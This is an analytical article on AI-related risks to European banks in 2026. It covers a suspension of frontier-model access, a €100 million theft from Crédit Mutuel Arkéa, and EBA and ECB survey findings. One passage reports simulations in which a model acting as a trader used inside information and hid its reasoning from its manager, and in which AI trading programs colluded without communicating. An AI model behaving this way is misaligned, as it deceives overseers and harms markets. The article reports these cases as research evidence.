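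Lagarde described how US law abruptly cut Europe off from two advanced models in June 2026, when an export-control directive led their provider to suspend access. Access to one, a general-use model, returned weeks later, but the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Her description matches Anthropic's withdrawal of its latest models. A bank that had built its customer assistant on the general-use model alone would have lost the assistant for weeks, whereas most outages last hours.

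Lagarde wants Europe to develop its own AI. Stan's *Lagarde* (2026) reported that the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5%, a gap that Lagarde considers a bargaining chip against Europe. Two weeks later, she predicted that access to frontier models would become a fundamental matter of national security, according to ABC Color's *Lagarde* (2026).

More data centres in Europe would not by themselves have prevented the June suspension, because the directive applied to the models and their provider was subject to American law wherever its computers were. European computing power helps if there is a model to run on it that no foreign government can withdraw. That could be a model from a European developer or an open-weight model, which a bank can keep running once it has downloaded a copy, whatever the developer does later. However, open-weight models trail the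 best restricted ones, and the bank would have to run and secure the model itself. An older model may be good enough for summarising loan files, but a delay of several months could matter a great deal when a bank is trying to find software flaws before attackers do.

### Benefits and known harm

Banks have reasons to accept some of these risks. AI can help with fraud checks and software flaws, and it can do routine work cheaply. Seven in ten EU securities firms expect to invest more in AI, according to a survey cited by The Brussels Times. That shows confidence in the benefits, though firms may not have measured their gains so far.

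Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) summarises a September 2025 panel of officials and industry figures. One official called the potential benefits immense and suggested judging the risks by whether the financial sector can continue to finance the real economy. By that standard, a week-long outage of a customer assistant does little damage. A credit model that wrongly turns down small businesses at five banks does much more, even though it causes no outage and perhaps no complaints. The standard is less useful for leaks and stolen payments, which can ruin a customer without affecting lending.

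The June suspension, in which users suddenly lost a supplier, is the clearest documented case of any risk in this section. It affected European users in general, and The Brussels Times reported no bank that had to stop a service because of it. The examples of the bakery's assistant, the Lisbon leak and the five banks with one credit model are hypothetical. Their mechanisms are well understood, but that is not evidence of how often they cause losses at banks.

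Lagarde's examples of AI systems misbehaving came from simulations. In one, a model playing the role of a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In another, AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating. This can happen if each program finds by trial and error that competing hard makes the others do the same, which reduces its own profit. Such collusion would be difficult to prosecute under rules that require an agreement, because there would be no messages to find. The experiments show that such misbehaviour is possible, but not how likely it is on real trading desks, because those also have loss limits, compliance staff and records of every order.

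Public incident data are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A bank whose AI agent cancelled the wrong standing order could report the error as a process failure. DORA would require a report only if the error counted as a major incident, which a single mistaken cancellation would not.

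## Early November 2026: The theft at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa

At the start of November 2026, criminals took roughly €100 million from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French cooperative banking group based near Brest. Its president thinks that AI helped them, but the bank has published no evidence of this. The group includes the Crédit Mutuel federations of Brittany and the South-West and the online bank Fortuneo. (Crédit Mutuel Alliance Fédérale is a separate group.)

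### From the first sign to the resumption of payments

On 27 October the bank noticed signs that someone had broken into the systems of one of its outside providers. Its president, Julien Carmona, told AFP that the bank cut its connection to the provider and informed the authorities, in an interview published by MoneyVox as *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa : un « braquage d'un genre nouveau »* (2026). He said there was no sign at that point that the intruders had taken anything they could use to enter the bank itself.

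The fraudulent transfers began five days later, on Sunday 1 November. The bank discovered the scale of the fraud on the morning of Tuesday 3 November, according to *Julien Carmona Says Bank Cyber Attack Drained €100 Million* (Shaw, 2026). It then blocked outside access to its systems, disconnected from the interbank payment system, deleted fake accounts and updated the passwords and keys that open its systems.

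By then ZachXBT, a pseudonymous American who traces stolen cryptocurrency, had already noticed the stolen money. On 2 November he wrote on his Telegram channel that an unnamed "European Union entity" had lost more than $106 million. He reported a further $27 million the next day and named the bank during the night, according to Journal du Net's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa reconnaît avoir subi une attaque informatique* (2026). Most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so a skilled observer can follow stolen money without access to the victim. If Shaw's date is right, ZachXBT published the rough size of the theft a day before the bank knew it.

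On Wednesday 4 November the bank confirmed that an attack on its computer systems had allowed "fraudulent operations". In an English press release, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2026) said that it had contained the incident, that operations were gradually resuming and that clients' assets were unaffected.

The bank had temporarily suspended "certain transactions" to prevent further fraud, and some customers' transfers went out late. After checks and extra security measures, nearly all operations resumed during the morning, according to the AFP text in Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa : cyberattaque pour près de 100 millions d'euros* (2026). Just after 5 p.m., Journal du Net still described some services, including transfers, as unavailable, so the recovery may have been slower for some customers.

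### Whose money it was

The attackers used the bank's own account to send money to other banks. They did not go through the accounts of its customers or subsidiaries, according to the bank's clarifications, summarised in *Cyberattaque au Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (Musset, 2026). A customer's balance is a debt that the bank owes the customer. A theft from the bank's own account does not reduce that debt, so the bank bears the loss.

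The bank is the only source for the statement about customers, but it would have trouble standing by it if it were false, because customers with money missing would have complained.

Carmona put the cost at 1% of the group's own funds, or about one quarter's profit. The profit comparison is consistent with the group's earnings of €230 million in the first half of 2026, or €115 million a quarter. The 1% figure implies own funds of about €10 billion. A bank with own funds of €200 million would have lost half of them in the same theft.

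The bank did not report any theft of customer data, but it warned customers of possible phishing, because other criminals could exploit their worry about the attack. Even without stolen data, a caller who claims to be from the bank's security team sounds more believable in the week after a theft that was on the news.

### The figures

| Date | Who gave the figure | Amount | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
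| 2 November | ZachXBT | more than $106 million | losses of an unnamed EU entity |
| 3 November | ZachXBT | more than $133 million in all, about €118 million | the same, with later findings |
| 4 November, first statement | the bank | none | |
| 4 November, evening | the bank | about €100 million, provisional | the size of the attack |
| 5 November | AFP | possibly over €100 million | the loss |
| 12 November | Carmona | about €100 million | the financial consequences |
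| 19 November | AFP | more than €100 million | the money stolen |

The €118 million figure is ZachXBT's dollar total converted into euros. Le Monde Informatique's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'un piratage de 118 M€* (2026) explained that it spread through the regional newspaper Le Télégramme. Xinhua's *France : un groupe bancaire victime d'une cyberattaque* (2026) reported that the bank called the figure the right order of magnitude but did not confirm it. Musset presented this as an admission that the sum could reach €118 million, which goes slightly further than the bank's statement.

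Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa : les questions en suspens après la cyberattaque* (2026) carried AFP's wording "possibly over". Two weeks later AFP wrote "more than" without giving a new source, so its later figure is probably not a new measurement. The dollar amounts in the press are also inconsistent. Gulf News' *French bank says cyberattack stole around $100m* (2026) gives around $100 million in its headline and $112 million in its summary.

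The estimates may also measure different things. ZachXBT could see money only once it had become cryptocurrency, so he would have missed anything a receiving bank froze before then. He could also have counted money unrelated to the theft. The bank could see every transfer that left its account, but it was still assessing the total on 4 November.

The bank said that evening that it had blocked part of the money, without saying how much, and was trying to recover more. ZachXBT's total and Carmona's would both be correct if €118 million was stolen and the bank had recovered €18 million by 12 November, but that is only one possibility. The bank is not known to have published the amount recovered by early December.

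Even the lower figure is about a seventh of the total that banks in the EBA's June data lost to ICT events in 2025. It is more than 3,000 times that year's average ICT loss.

### How the attackers got in and moved the money

The bank said the attackers came through the platform of an outside provider, which it has not named, and reached the group's systems directly from there. It ruled out human error on its own side. It also denied press reports that the attackers had entered through Fortuneo.

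Carmona said that the attackers generated fake Fortuneo IBANs (standard international account numbers) and used them to trigger payments from the group's own account. This is consistent with the denial if the attackers, once inside the group's systems, invented Fortuneo account numbers to make their payments look routine. The bank has not explained why its systems accepted orders linked to accounts that did not exist.

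The payments went out as instant transfers, which Carmona said have fewer controls than ordinary ones. They also run at weekends, when fewer staff are at work. The bank has not published the number of transfers or their size. For example, 2,000 transfers of €50,000 would total €100 million. Spread over two days, that would be one transfer every 86 seconds, a rate that a large bank could easily mistake for normal traffic.

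The money went to real accounts at other European banks. Carmona said the criminals had opened these accounts themselves, which he took as a sign of long preparation. The criminals then sent the money to cryptocurrency platforms to hide where it went. Several platforms, including Kraken and Crypto.com, reportedly restricted accounts linked to the transfers. Le Monde Informatique found no sign that anyone had hacked the platforms.

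Strong customer authentication could not have stopped the theft, because no customer was involved. Cutting the connection on 27 October did not stop it either, possibly because the attackers had already copied a key from the provider and that key still worked. The bank has not confirmed this, but the credential update on 3 November is consistent with it. A bank whose supplier has been breached would be wise to replace every key the supplier held, even without proof that any were taken.

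### What the bank meant by "unprecedented" sophistication

Carmona called the attack unprecedented in its sophistication and technical skill. Most of the details he gave were about planning and disguise. He said the criminals prepared for a long time, opened accounts in advance, entered through a supplier, and did everything they could to make the transfers look legitimate. He did not describe a new kind of software flaw or attack technique.

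Much of the plan has a precedent. In February 2016, hackers posing as Bangladesh's central bank ordered payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They struck as a weekend began, used accounts in the Philippines that accomplices had opened months earlier, and laundered much of the money through casinos. They stole $81 million, years before criminals had useful generative AI.

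Carmona also said that his bank was the first French one, and he believed the first European one, to suffer a successful attack of this sort. That is hard to check, because a bank that loses its own money has good reason not to disclose it. A bank that has been robbed also has an interest in describing the thieves as exceptionally skilled, because otherwise its controls would seem weak. Carmona may still be right, since he has seen internal records that outsiders have not.

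### Has anyone established a role for AI or the provider?

The bank said that AI and a third-party provider both played a part in the theft. No investigator, court or public authority is known to have made either claim.

The claim about the provider has better support. The bank reported an intrusion at the provider on 27 October, before any money was missing, so it did not invent the provider's role to excuse the loss. But no one has yet proven that the intruders took something from the provider that let them into the bank.

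The only basis for saying that AI was involved is Carmona's judgement that advanced AI "very probably" helped, and Shaw noted that the bank had provided no evidence for it. The judgement is plausible, because by November 2026 a well-equipped gang could hardly have avoided using AI tools, and the UK tests earlier in the year had shown that models could complete long simulated attacks. But "helped" could mean as little as using a chatbot to translate the forms for opening a bank account. Whether AI mattered depends on whether the same people could have carried out the theft without it, and how much harder it would have been.

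Investigators could find better evidence. Seized computers might hold the attackers' conversations with a model, an AI company might recognise the activity in its logs, or the bank's access records might show an intruder trying hundreds of approaches faster than a person could type.

### The inquiry and the official reaction

The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received the bank's complaint on the morning of 4 November, opened an inquiry at once and assigned it to OFAC, the French police's anti-cybercrime office. The suspected offence is an attack on a data-processing system by an organised gang. The wording of the offence does not refer to AI or a supplier.

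Nobody had claimed responsibility by 12 November, when Carmona said the bank had no information about who the attackers were. As of early December, no arrests, charges or official account of the method were known. A month is a short time to trace the money through banks in several countries and then through cryptocurrency platforms.

The bank said it had informed its supervisors. If it classified the theft as a major incident on 3 November and used all the time DORA allows, its final report, including the cause, would be due around 7 December. That report goes to the authorities, not the public. EU law also requires supervisors to keep information about individual banks confidential, so little can be concluded from their silence about the case.

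On 18 November the ECB called for more cooperation against cyberattacks, citing rapid progress in AI and the growing number of attacks, according to Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026). Its call concerned the financial sector as a whole and does not show how the criminals robbed the bank in Brittany.

### Why AFP set the theft beside the EBA's report

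The next day AFP covered the EBA's warning. MoneyVox's *Les risques de cyberattaques et de fraudes accrus par l'IA* (2026) quotes the EBA on digitalisation and operational risk, then adds in the same sentence that the report came nearly three weeks after the theft. AFP made this comparison itself. The theft gave readers a recent, concrete example of an abstract risk, and AFP had interviewed Carmona only a week before. Journalists often make such comparisons. AFP's early November story had ended by noting that the theft came less than a week after a $6.3 billion hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, without suggesting that the two were connected.

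However, the sentence quotes the words about unprecedented sophistication without naming the speaker, as does the Spanish version in Aristegui Noticias' *La IA aumenta el riesgo de ciberataques y fraudes bancarios* (2026). A reader could easily mistake Carmona's assessment for the EBA's. MoneyVox's own summary goes further, presenting the theft as an example of the cyber risk, fraud and technological dependence that digitalisation brings.

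The timing of the theft and the EBA's report is not evidence that the theft involved AI. The EBA would have published its autumn report even without the theft. The first transfers also went out one day after the ECB's deadline for large banks to submit their plans against AI-enabled attacks, and that timing is not evidence of a connection either.

The theft is modest evidence that the danger has grown. Suppose thefts of this size used to hit an EU bank once every ten years on average and now do so once every five. The chance of at least one in a given year would have risen from about 10% to 18%. But the theft gives no reason to single out AI as the cause. Euro area banks have had to offer instant transfers since October 2025, and that change alone could have made this kind of theft easier.

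The case is also an imperfect example of the EBA's worry about disruption spreading from major providers. By Crédit Mutuel Arkéa's own account, the thieves got into one bank through a provider, which could happen just as easily with a small supplier that no other bank uses.

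## 19 November 2026: What the European Banking Authority reported

On 19 November the EBA published its Risk Assessment Report, along with the results of its autumn questionnaire and a note on lending to small and medium-sized firms. The full title of the press release names three pressures on banks: government debt, vulnerable borrowers and "rising cyber threats". Neither the title nor the EBA's summary mentions AI. The summary and AFP's story give none of the report's figures on operational risk, so the survey and loss figures used here to test its findings come from earlier rounds.

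The warning departed less from earlier EBA statements than the coverage implied. In December 2025 the EBA's *Strong capital and profitability in EU/EEA banks* (2025) had already called for continued vigilance over "increasing operational risks". The title of the June release, the EBA's *EU/EEA banks remain resilient amid rising geopolitical, market and technological risks* (2026), was a little more specific, and the November title named cyber threats. The EBA judged the banks financially strong all three times.

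### Five findings and the evidence for them

The EBA said in November that cyber threats were rising, although in June it had found no material increase in attacks. It could test the November claim against two counts it collects from banks: attacks that caused or could have caused a major ICT incident, and only those that did cause one.

The first count depends on how many attacks a bank notices. For example, two banks might each face 30 serious attempts in six months. One has good monitoring, recognises 12 and ticks the box for 11 to 20 attacks. The other notices three and ticks 1 to 10. The better-defended bank looks worse, and a bank that improves its monitoring will seem to come under heavier attack.

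The second count is more reliable, but it doesn't measure how large each attack was. The theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa would count as one successful attack, in the same band (1 to 5) as an attack that blocked a bank's website for a day.

Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) lists fraud among the risks that the EBA considers increasingly important. The EBA can draw on reported losses, because banks' supervisory returns have a separate category for fraud by outsiders. It also has banks' opinions, because they can choose fraud as a driver of operational risk in the questionnaire. These opinions are hard to interpret, because a bank worried about cloned voices could choose "fraud", "cyber risk and data security" or both.

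Customers bear most of the losses on fraudulent transfers, although AFP described the fraud as "against banks", and those losses do not appear in the banks' returns. New EU payment rules will shift some of them to the banks from about 2028. Banks' reported fraud losses could then jump even if criminals steal no more, so the EBA will have to separate the effect of the rules from any change in fraud in a future report.

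The finding on AI has the weakest numbers behind it. The loss returns have no separate category for cases in which a criminal used AI. In its spring questionnaire, the EBA asked banks in which types of ICT incident AI amplifies their vulnerabilities. They could choose among five types or answer "information not available", so a bank that thought AI had made no difference had no suitable answer. Of the 85 banks, any that thought this would presumably have chosen either "information not available" or whichever danger sounded most plausible. The answers can show which dangers banks associate with AI, but they are poor evidence that AI has increased the danger.

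**Technology providers.** According to La Nación, the EBA wrote that dependence on the main IT providers "could create channels" through which disruptions spread to many institutions. The best evidence for this would be a map of which banks use which providers. Losses and incident counts can't establish it because they don't show how the sector is connected.

The questionnaires have not produced such a map. In autumn 2025 the EBA asked banks how many outside firms supplied their AI for each of 19 uses. If all 85 banks had answered "one", they could have been using 85 different suppliers or the same one. In spring 2026 it asked whether the AI came from a large technology company and whether the bank ran it on its own computers or in a commercial cloud. Those answers are more useful, but banks did not have to name the company. The contract registers that banks keep under DORA do include suppliers'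 names, so supervisors can judge this risk better than readers of the survey can.

AFP reported that the EBA believes geopolitical tensions can amplify the threats to banks and critical financial infrastructure. This is plausible because a hostile government may want to stop a country's payments, while ordinary criminals just want money, and bank security designed to stop thieves may not stop a saboteur. But the EBA asks banks how attackers operated, not who they were, so its attack counts cannot show whether governments were responsible for more attacks.

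In autumn 2025 the EBA asked banks to rate the possible impact of nine geoeconomic factors from 1 to 5. Two of the factors were cyber-induced financial disruption and loss of access to payment infrastructure or key service providers. In spring 2026 it dropped the ratings and asked instead about dependence on providers outside the EU and the European Economic Area. The two questions overlap, but a bank that buys all its technology in Europe could still fear a cyberattack by a foreign government.

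### Three rounds of the questionnaire

The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2025) and *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) contain the exact questions from the earlier rounds. In the table, "not stated" means neither the EBA's November summary nor AFP's story gives the information.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that answered | 85 | 85 | not stated |
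| Answers received | September 2025 | March 2026 | not stated |
| Period of the cyberattack questions | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | not stated |
| Banks reporting 11 or more attacks that caused or could have caused a major incident | 7% | 11% | not stated |
| Main drivers of operational risk | 11 options, up to three choices | same options and limit; 74% chose cyber risk | not stated |
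| Methods used in successful attacks | 10 options, no stated limit | same options, up to three choices | not stated |
| Questions about AI | number of suppliers, reasons for using them, problems | techniques, origin, hosting, vulnerabilities that AI amplifies | not stated |

The spring answers on cyberattacks cover the second half of 2025, although the EBA labelled them "first half of 2026". The attacks they describe took place at least three months before Anthropic announced its flaw-finding model in April. If the EBA kept to the same pattern, the autumn 2026 round covered January to June 2026 and was the first to include any time after the announcement, but only about twelve weeks. The spring 2027 round would cover the November theft at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa.

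Of the 85 banks, 84 took part in both of the first two rounds, if banks that merged or changed their names are counted as the same. A change in the results between those rounds is therefore very unlikely to come from a change in the sample.

The increase may still be small. If all 85 banks answered, the rise from 7% to 11% means that nine banks instead of six reported 11 or more attacks. A bank going from 10 attacks to 11 would raise that percentage, but one going from 11 to 20 would not. Three more banks are too few to establish a trend, particularly when better monitoring can also increase the number of attacks banks report.

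The share of banks reporting no serious attacks rose from 42% to 56% in a year, while slightly more banks than in the previous round reported a great many. Attackers may have been concentrating on fewer banks, but the comparison is loose because the first change is over a year and the second over six months.

Some attacks may also appear in more than one bank's answers. The EBA asks each bank to answer for the whole group it heads, but subsidiaries of several large groups also answer separately. Erste Group of Austria and its Czech, Romanian and Slovak banks are all on the list, so an attack that hit all three subsidiaries could appear in four of the 85 answers. At least a dozen banks on the spring list belong to a group that also answered.

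The survey also cannot test the EBA's June concern that smaller banks are especially vulnerable to frontier models, because it does not cover small local savings banks. The respondents include very large banks such as BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, and most of the smaller respondents, such as Bank of Valletta in Malta, are among the largest banks in their own countries.

The questions about attack methods offered the same options in both rounds, but in the spring the EBA limited banks to choosing three. A bank that had suffered attacks by phishing, data theft, ransomware and a compromised supplier could report all four in the autumn but had to leave one out in the spring. The share of banks reporting supplier attacks could therefore have fallen even if there were as many of these attacks as before.

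The rounds have almost nothing in common on AI. The EBA replaced its questions about the number of AI suppliers with questions about techniques and hosting, and changed its definition of agentic AI. The 2025 glossary gave chatbots as an example. The 2026 glossary defines agentic AI as systems that use large language models and act with a high level of autonomy, "based on certain rules", and does not mention chatbots. A bank with a simple customer chatbot might have counted it as agentic under the first definition but not the second. Anyone using the survey to track how many banks have AI agents will have to start from spring 2026.

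The change between spring and autumn 2026 was therefore in the EBA's emphasis. Its June title referred to "technological risks" and its November title to "rising cyber threats". The new wording may reflect new survey answers, the summer's warnings from other authorities, or both. Neither the summary nor AFP's story gives the reason.

### Did the EBA say that AI raises the risk?

AFP's story mixes quotations from the report with AFP's own summary. The difference matters for headlines like the one in Aristegui Noticias, that AI increases the risk of cyberattacks and bank fraud. Both columns below are translated from the Spanish version, so the EBA's English wording may differ slightly.

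| Subject | AFP's summary | Words quoted from the EBA |
|---|---|---|
| AI and crime | using AI raises the risks of cyberattacks and fraud against banks | none |
| Digitalisation | none | "creates opportunities while redefining operational risks" |
| Geopolitics | tensions can amplify threats to banks and infrastructure | none |
| Providers | dependence on the main IT providers | "could create channels" for disruptions to spread |
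| Productivity and customer service | banks expect AI to improve them | none |
| Banks' defences | banks already use AI | "to detect weaknesses in systems and strengthen controls" |

The claim in the headline is the only one that AFP did not support with a quotation from the EBA. The closest quotation is about digitalisation, which includes AI but also mobile apps, instant payments and rented servers. "Redefining" is also weaker than "raising", because operational risks can change without growing. For example, a bank that replaces paper forms with software will have fewer typing errors but more software failures.

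AFP's headline is most likely a fair, if blunt, summary of the EBA's opinion. The EBA had written in June that frontier models increase cyber risk, and it is unlikely to have become less worried over the summer, when it backed the ESRB's warning. But readers may take the headline to mean that banks have suffered more attacks or losses because of AI, which neither the earlier survey rounds nor the EBA's loss data can show.

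The headline also leaves unclear whether "the use of AI" means use by criminals or by banks. The words "against banks" suggest criminals, while the remark about digitalisation fits the banks' own systems better. The November warning probably refers to both, since the EBA's spring questionnaire covers both. The questionnaire's first option for how AI amplifies vulnerabilities covers deepfakes and automated phishing, which are attackers' tools. Its last covers failures of AI systems, such as a language model that misbehaves or follows a stranger's instructions. Another option, on leaks of confidential data, includes both attacks carried out with AI and attacks on a bank's own AI.

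AI also affects the defence. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts on a country's banks in a year and 0.2% of them, or two, succeed. AI then lets the criminals make 2,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Successful attacks out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.2%: banks' defences do not improve | 4 |
| 0.15%: they improve somewhat | 3 |
| 0.1%: they improve enough to cancel the increase | 2 |
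| 0.08%: they improve by more than that | 1.6 |

The threat has doubled in every row, so an authority could correctly warn that AI has made criminals more dangerous. But in the last row banks suffer fewer successful attacks than before, so "AI raises the risk" is true only in the first two rows. Telling which row applies would require data on both attempted and successful attacks. The EBA says banks use AI to strengthen their controls, which is a reason not to assume the first row.

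The first two rows seem more likely for smaller banks that lack the staff to respond quickly, at least for the next few years. A large bank with good access to the best models might already be in the third or fourth row.

### The benefits the EBA lists

According to AFP's story, banks expect AI to make employees more productive and improve customer service, and they already use it to find weaknesses in their systems. The two expected benefits are opinions about the future, and banks that have just paid for an AI system have some reason to be optimistic. Their current use of AI is a fact, but it shows only that they find the tools worth having.

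The spring questionnaire could not have measured the third benefit. It lists 19 uses of AI, from identifying customers to estimating carbon footprints, but not searching for software flaws. The nearest option is maintenance of IT systems and cash machines, so a bank that used a frontier model to look for flaws in its payment software had no obvious place to report it.

A bank could measure the gain without difficulty by recording how many serious flaws its AI tools found, how many of those its other tests had missed, and how many of the missed flaws it had repaired. If the tools found 200 flaws, other tests had already caught 150, and the bank repaired 30 of the remaining 50, the benefit would be 30 repaired flaws, and advertising all 200 discoveries would exaggerate it.

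Estimates of productivity gains need the same care. Suppose an AI assistant cuts the time to draft a customer letter from 20 minutes to 5, but an employee then spends 8 minutes checking it. The bank saves 7 minutes per letter, rather than the 15 saved in drafting. If one letter in 50 contains a mistake that takes three hours to put right, corrections add an average of 3.6 minutes per letter, and the saving falls to 3.4 minutes. The mistakes are also operational risk events, so the same assistant can be an example of both the benefits and the risks that the EBA lists.

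### What capital can absorb

The EBA gives no ratios for capital, liquidity or profit in its summary, but adds that banks continued to increase their financing of the economy. In its November review, the ECB likewise found that high capital ratios were supporting euro-area banks and that their profit outlook was still positive, though with wide differences between countries.

These strengths help a great deal when a bank loses money. A bank with €100 billion in loans and other assets might owe €93 billion to depositors and other lenders, leaving €7 billion as its capital. If thieves take €100 million of the bank's own money, its assets fall to €99.9 billion and its capital to €6.9 billion. If the bank normally earns €700 million a year, it makes up the loss in a little over seven weeks.

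EU rules require banks to hold capital for operational risk. The amount depends mainly on the business indicator, a measure of a bank's income and volume of business. The requirement is 12% of the first €1 billion and 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion must therefore hold €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million. The formula does not include how quickly a bank installs patches or how many suppliers it has, so two banks with the same indicator get the same result even if one has excellent security and the other has left inspectors' findings unaddressed for years. Supervisors can correct for this in the annual review by asking the less secure bank to hold more capital.

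Now suppose an attack stops payments for a week at the same bank, which has 2 million customers. The bank spends €20 million on engineers and extra staff, pays each customer €10 in compensation (another €20 million) and loses €15 million in fees. The total is €55 million, or less than 1% of the bank's capital. The outage reduces capital by about half as much as the theft.

The outage is far worse for customers than the theft, in which none of them lost money. During the outage, 2 million people may be unable to pay their rent or receive their wages, and a small company that cannot pay its suppliers for a week may lose an important contract. Almost none of this harm appears in the bank's accounts. Doubling the bank's capital to €14 billion would not restore payments any sooner, because engineers would still have to find the intruder, rebuild the systems and check that the records were correct.

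Liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets a bank uses to meet withdrawals, has a similar limit. EU rules require a bank to hold enough to survive 30 days of heavy outflows. But a bank with €15 billion in its central bank account cannot send any of it to other banks if its payment system is down.

The outage can even increase the bank's liquidity while reducing that of other banks. If the bank normally receives €5 billion a day from other banks and sends them the same amount, but can now only receive payments, it accumulates an extra €5 billion a day. After three days the other banks are missing €15 billion they had expected. They may delay their own payments or borrow from the central bank, so the problem spreads even to banks that share no technology with the first one. A supervisor who looked only at the first bank's liquidity would think its position was improving.

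Financial strength does help indirectly. A profitable bank can afford to build a second data centre, replace a thirty-year-old ledger and hire the specialists it needs, if its managers decide to. After an outage, it can easily compensate customers, and if it has plenty of liquid assets, it can meet withdrawals from those who have lost patience. If customers withdrew 5% of €80 billion in deposits when the systems reopened, the bank could pay the €4 billion from its €15 billion of liquid assets. High capital also makes customers less likely to fear for their savings and try to withdraw much more.

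The EBA's judgement that banks are resilient is reassuring about whether they would survive an attack, but much less so about how long customers would have to wait for payments to resume. Assessing that requires knowing how quickly each bank can restore its payments from clean backups, and when it last tried. A bank that has completed a full recovery in an 18-hour rehearsal is better prepared for a destructive attack than one with twice the capital and an untested plan.

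### What the EBA asks of banks, and how banks have responded

In its November summary, the EBA asks for "continued vigilance", which is too general for a security team to act on. Its June advice on updating and testing software was more practical.

The EBA returned to the subject in August, in a joint statement with its two sister agencies. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026), the agencies wrote that the rapid development of frontier models was creating new ICT risks, and that financial institutions and supervisors had to act quickly. The statement built on existing EU rules, the European Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, and recent work by the ESRB, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the ECB's banking supervisors.

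The agencies' description differs slightly from the one in Claudia Buch's July letter, which treated the risks as existing ones made faster and larger. Faster versions of existing risks mainly require a bank to do its usual patching, monitoring and rehearsing sooner. Any new risks would also require controls it has never had, such as limits on what an AI agent may do after reading a stranger's message. Buch's description fits software flaws better and the agencies' fits banks' own AI systems better, so a bank would do well to plan for both.

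AFP quoted no bank or banking association in its story about the November report. A bank has little to gain from answering such a warning in public, because agreeing may make customers wonder whether their money is safe and disagreeing will look foolish after the next attack.

The questionnaire offers some indirect evidence of what banks are doing. In the spring, the EBA asked about dependence on providers from outside the EU and the European Economic Area. Banks that saw a risk could say either that they had no countermeasures yet or that countermeasures were "underway / implemented". The second answer is too broad, because a bank that had asked a consultant to list European cloud companies could give the same answer as one that had already moved its payment system to a second provider and tested it. If the EBA split this answer in two, it could see how many banks had finished the work.

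The EBA also asked banks which three areas took the largest share of their spending on digital systems, with ICT and cyber security as one of six options. The answers show each bank's priorities but not how much it spent. A small bank might rank security first and spend €2 million on it, while a large bank might rank it fourth and spend €200 million. Banks also had to say whether the money in each area went mainly on new systems or on maintaining old ones. This is useful because a bank can spend heavily on security for years just to keep an ageing system safe enough to use.

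## November and December 2026: What other European supervisors found and planned

The EBA's report came out during a run of ECB publications. On 16 November the ECB released a study of how AI changes cyberattacks, and on 18 November it published the *Financial Stability Review* containing the study. On 19 November, the day of the EBA's warning, the ECB announced banks' capital requirements for 2027 and its supervisory priorities for the next three years.

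### Why attackers may gain first

In *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn (2026) examined what recent advances in AI mean for attackers, banks and the financial system. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), they argued that attackers could gain an advantage over banks, at least in the near term.

They started with costs: cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, so people who lacked the skills or money can now try. Banks have to pay for the most advanced models and follow rules on how they use them, and regulation slows their decisions. A bank that wants an agent to search its own network must first decide which systems the agent may touch, test it and get approval, while a gang can start the same afternoon. The gang also needs only one way in, and a bank that repairs 99% of its 300 dangerous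 flaws still has three.

The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said at a press conference on 18 November that the new models make even non-state attackers better at hacking, according to Journal du Net. States have geopolitical reasons to hold back, because a government that shut down another country's banks would risk sanctions or retaliation. A gang that nobody can identify has much less to lose. Two days later Christine Lagarde said that "toxic states" might be financing some attackers, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). Both could be right, since a state that fears retaliation has a reason to pay a gang to attack for it.

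Unequal access to models makes the imbalance worse. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mostly American. Within four months of its April release, Chinese models matched it on simpler cybersecurity tests. These models generally cost much less than American ones, and users can often download and modify them. By about August, a criminal could have had a tool as good as Mythos for the easier work without asking anyone's permission. A European bank that first got access to Mythos in October would have had no head start on the easier flaws, but might still have had one on the harder ones. European models improved more slowly, so a bank that avoids both American and Chinese suppliers has to accept a weaker tool.

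### What the study's data can show

The study combined records of past attacks, retrieved on 10 November, with AI test results retrieved on 11 November and comparisons of models' prices. The attack records come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The repository leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money.

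The recorded number of attacks has risen, but the repository also widened its rules for including them on 1 February 2023. For example, if 100 attacks happened every month, and the old rules captured 20 of them and the new rules captured 30, the count would rise by 50% even though the number of attacks had not changed. Reporting delays have the opposite effect, making recent months look quieter than they were. Wendelborn and his co-authors acknowledged these limits.

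Vujčić told reporters that cyberattacks are becoming more frequent. He may well be right, but data of this kind can't show how much of the increase is real or how much AI caused. They also don't contradict the EBA's questionnaire, in which a larger share of banks than before reported no serious attacks. The repository covers hospitals, ministries and power companies as well as banks, so attacks could increase overall while banks suffer fewer.

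Easy tests can also make unequal models look equal. Two models might each solve 48 of 50 easy tasks, even though one would solve 30 of 50 hard tasks and the other only 5. According to the study, only the most advanced models could manage the harder cybersecurity tests, so the four-month figure describes how quickly cheap models catch up on routine work. It is at the short end of the Bank of England's July estimate that open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by four to eight months.

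### Must defence cost more?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that defenders need expensive models while attackers can manage with cheap ones. If a free model can find a flaw in a bank's login page, the bank can run the same model on the page first. Unlike a criminal, the bank can also give the model the source code and check the page before it goes live.

A bank can also use a cheaper model for some of its work. For example, a bank with 10,000 programs to check might pay €100 per program with a frontier model or €5 with a cheaper one.

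| How the bank checks 10,000 programs | Cost |
|---|---|
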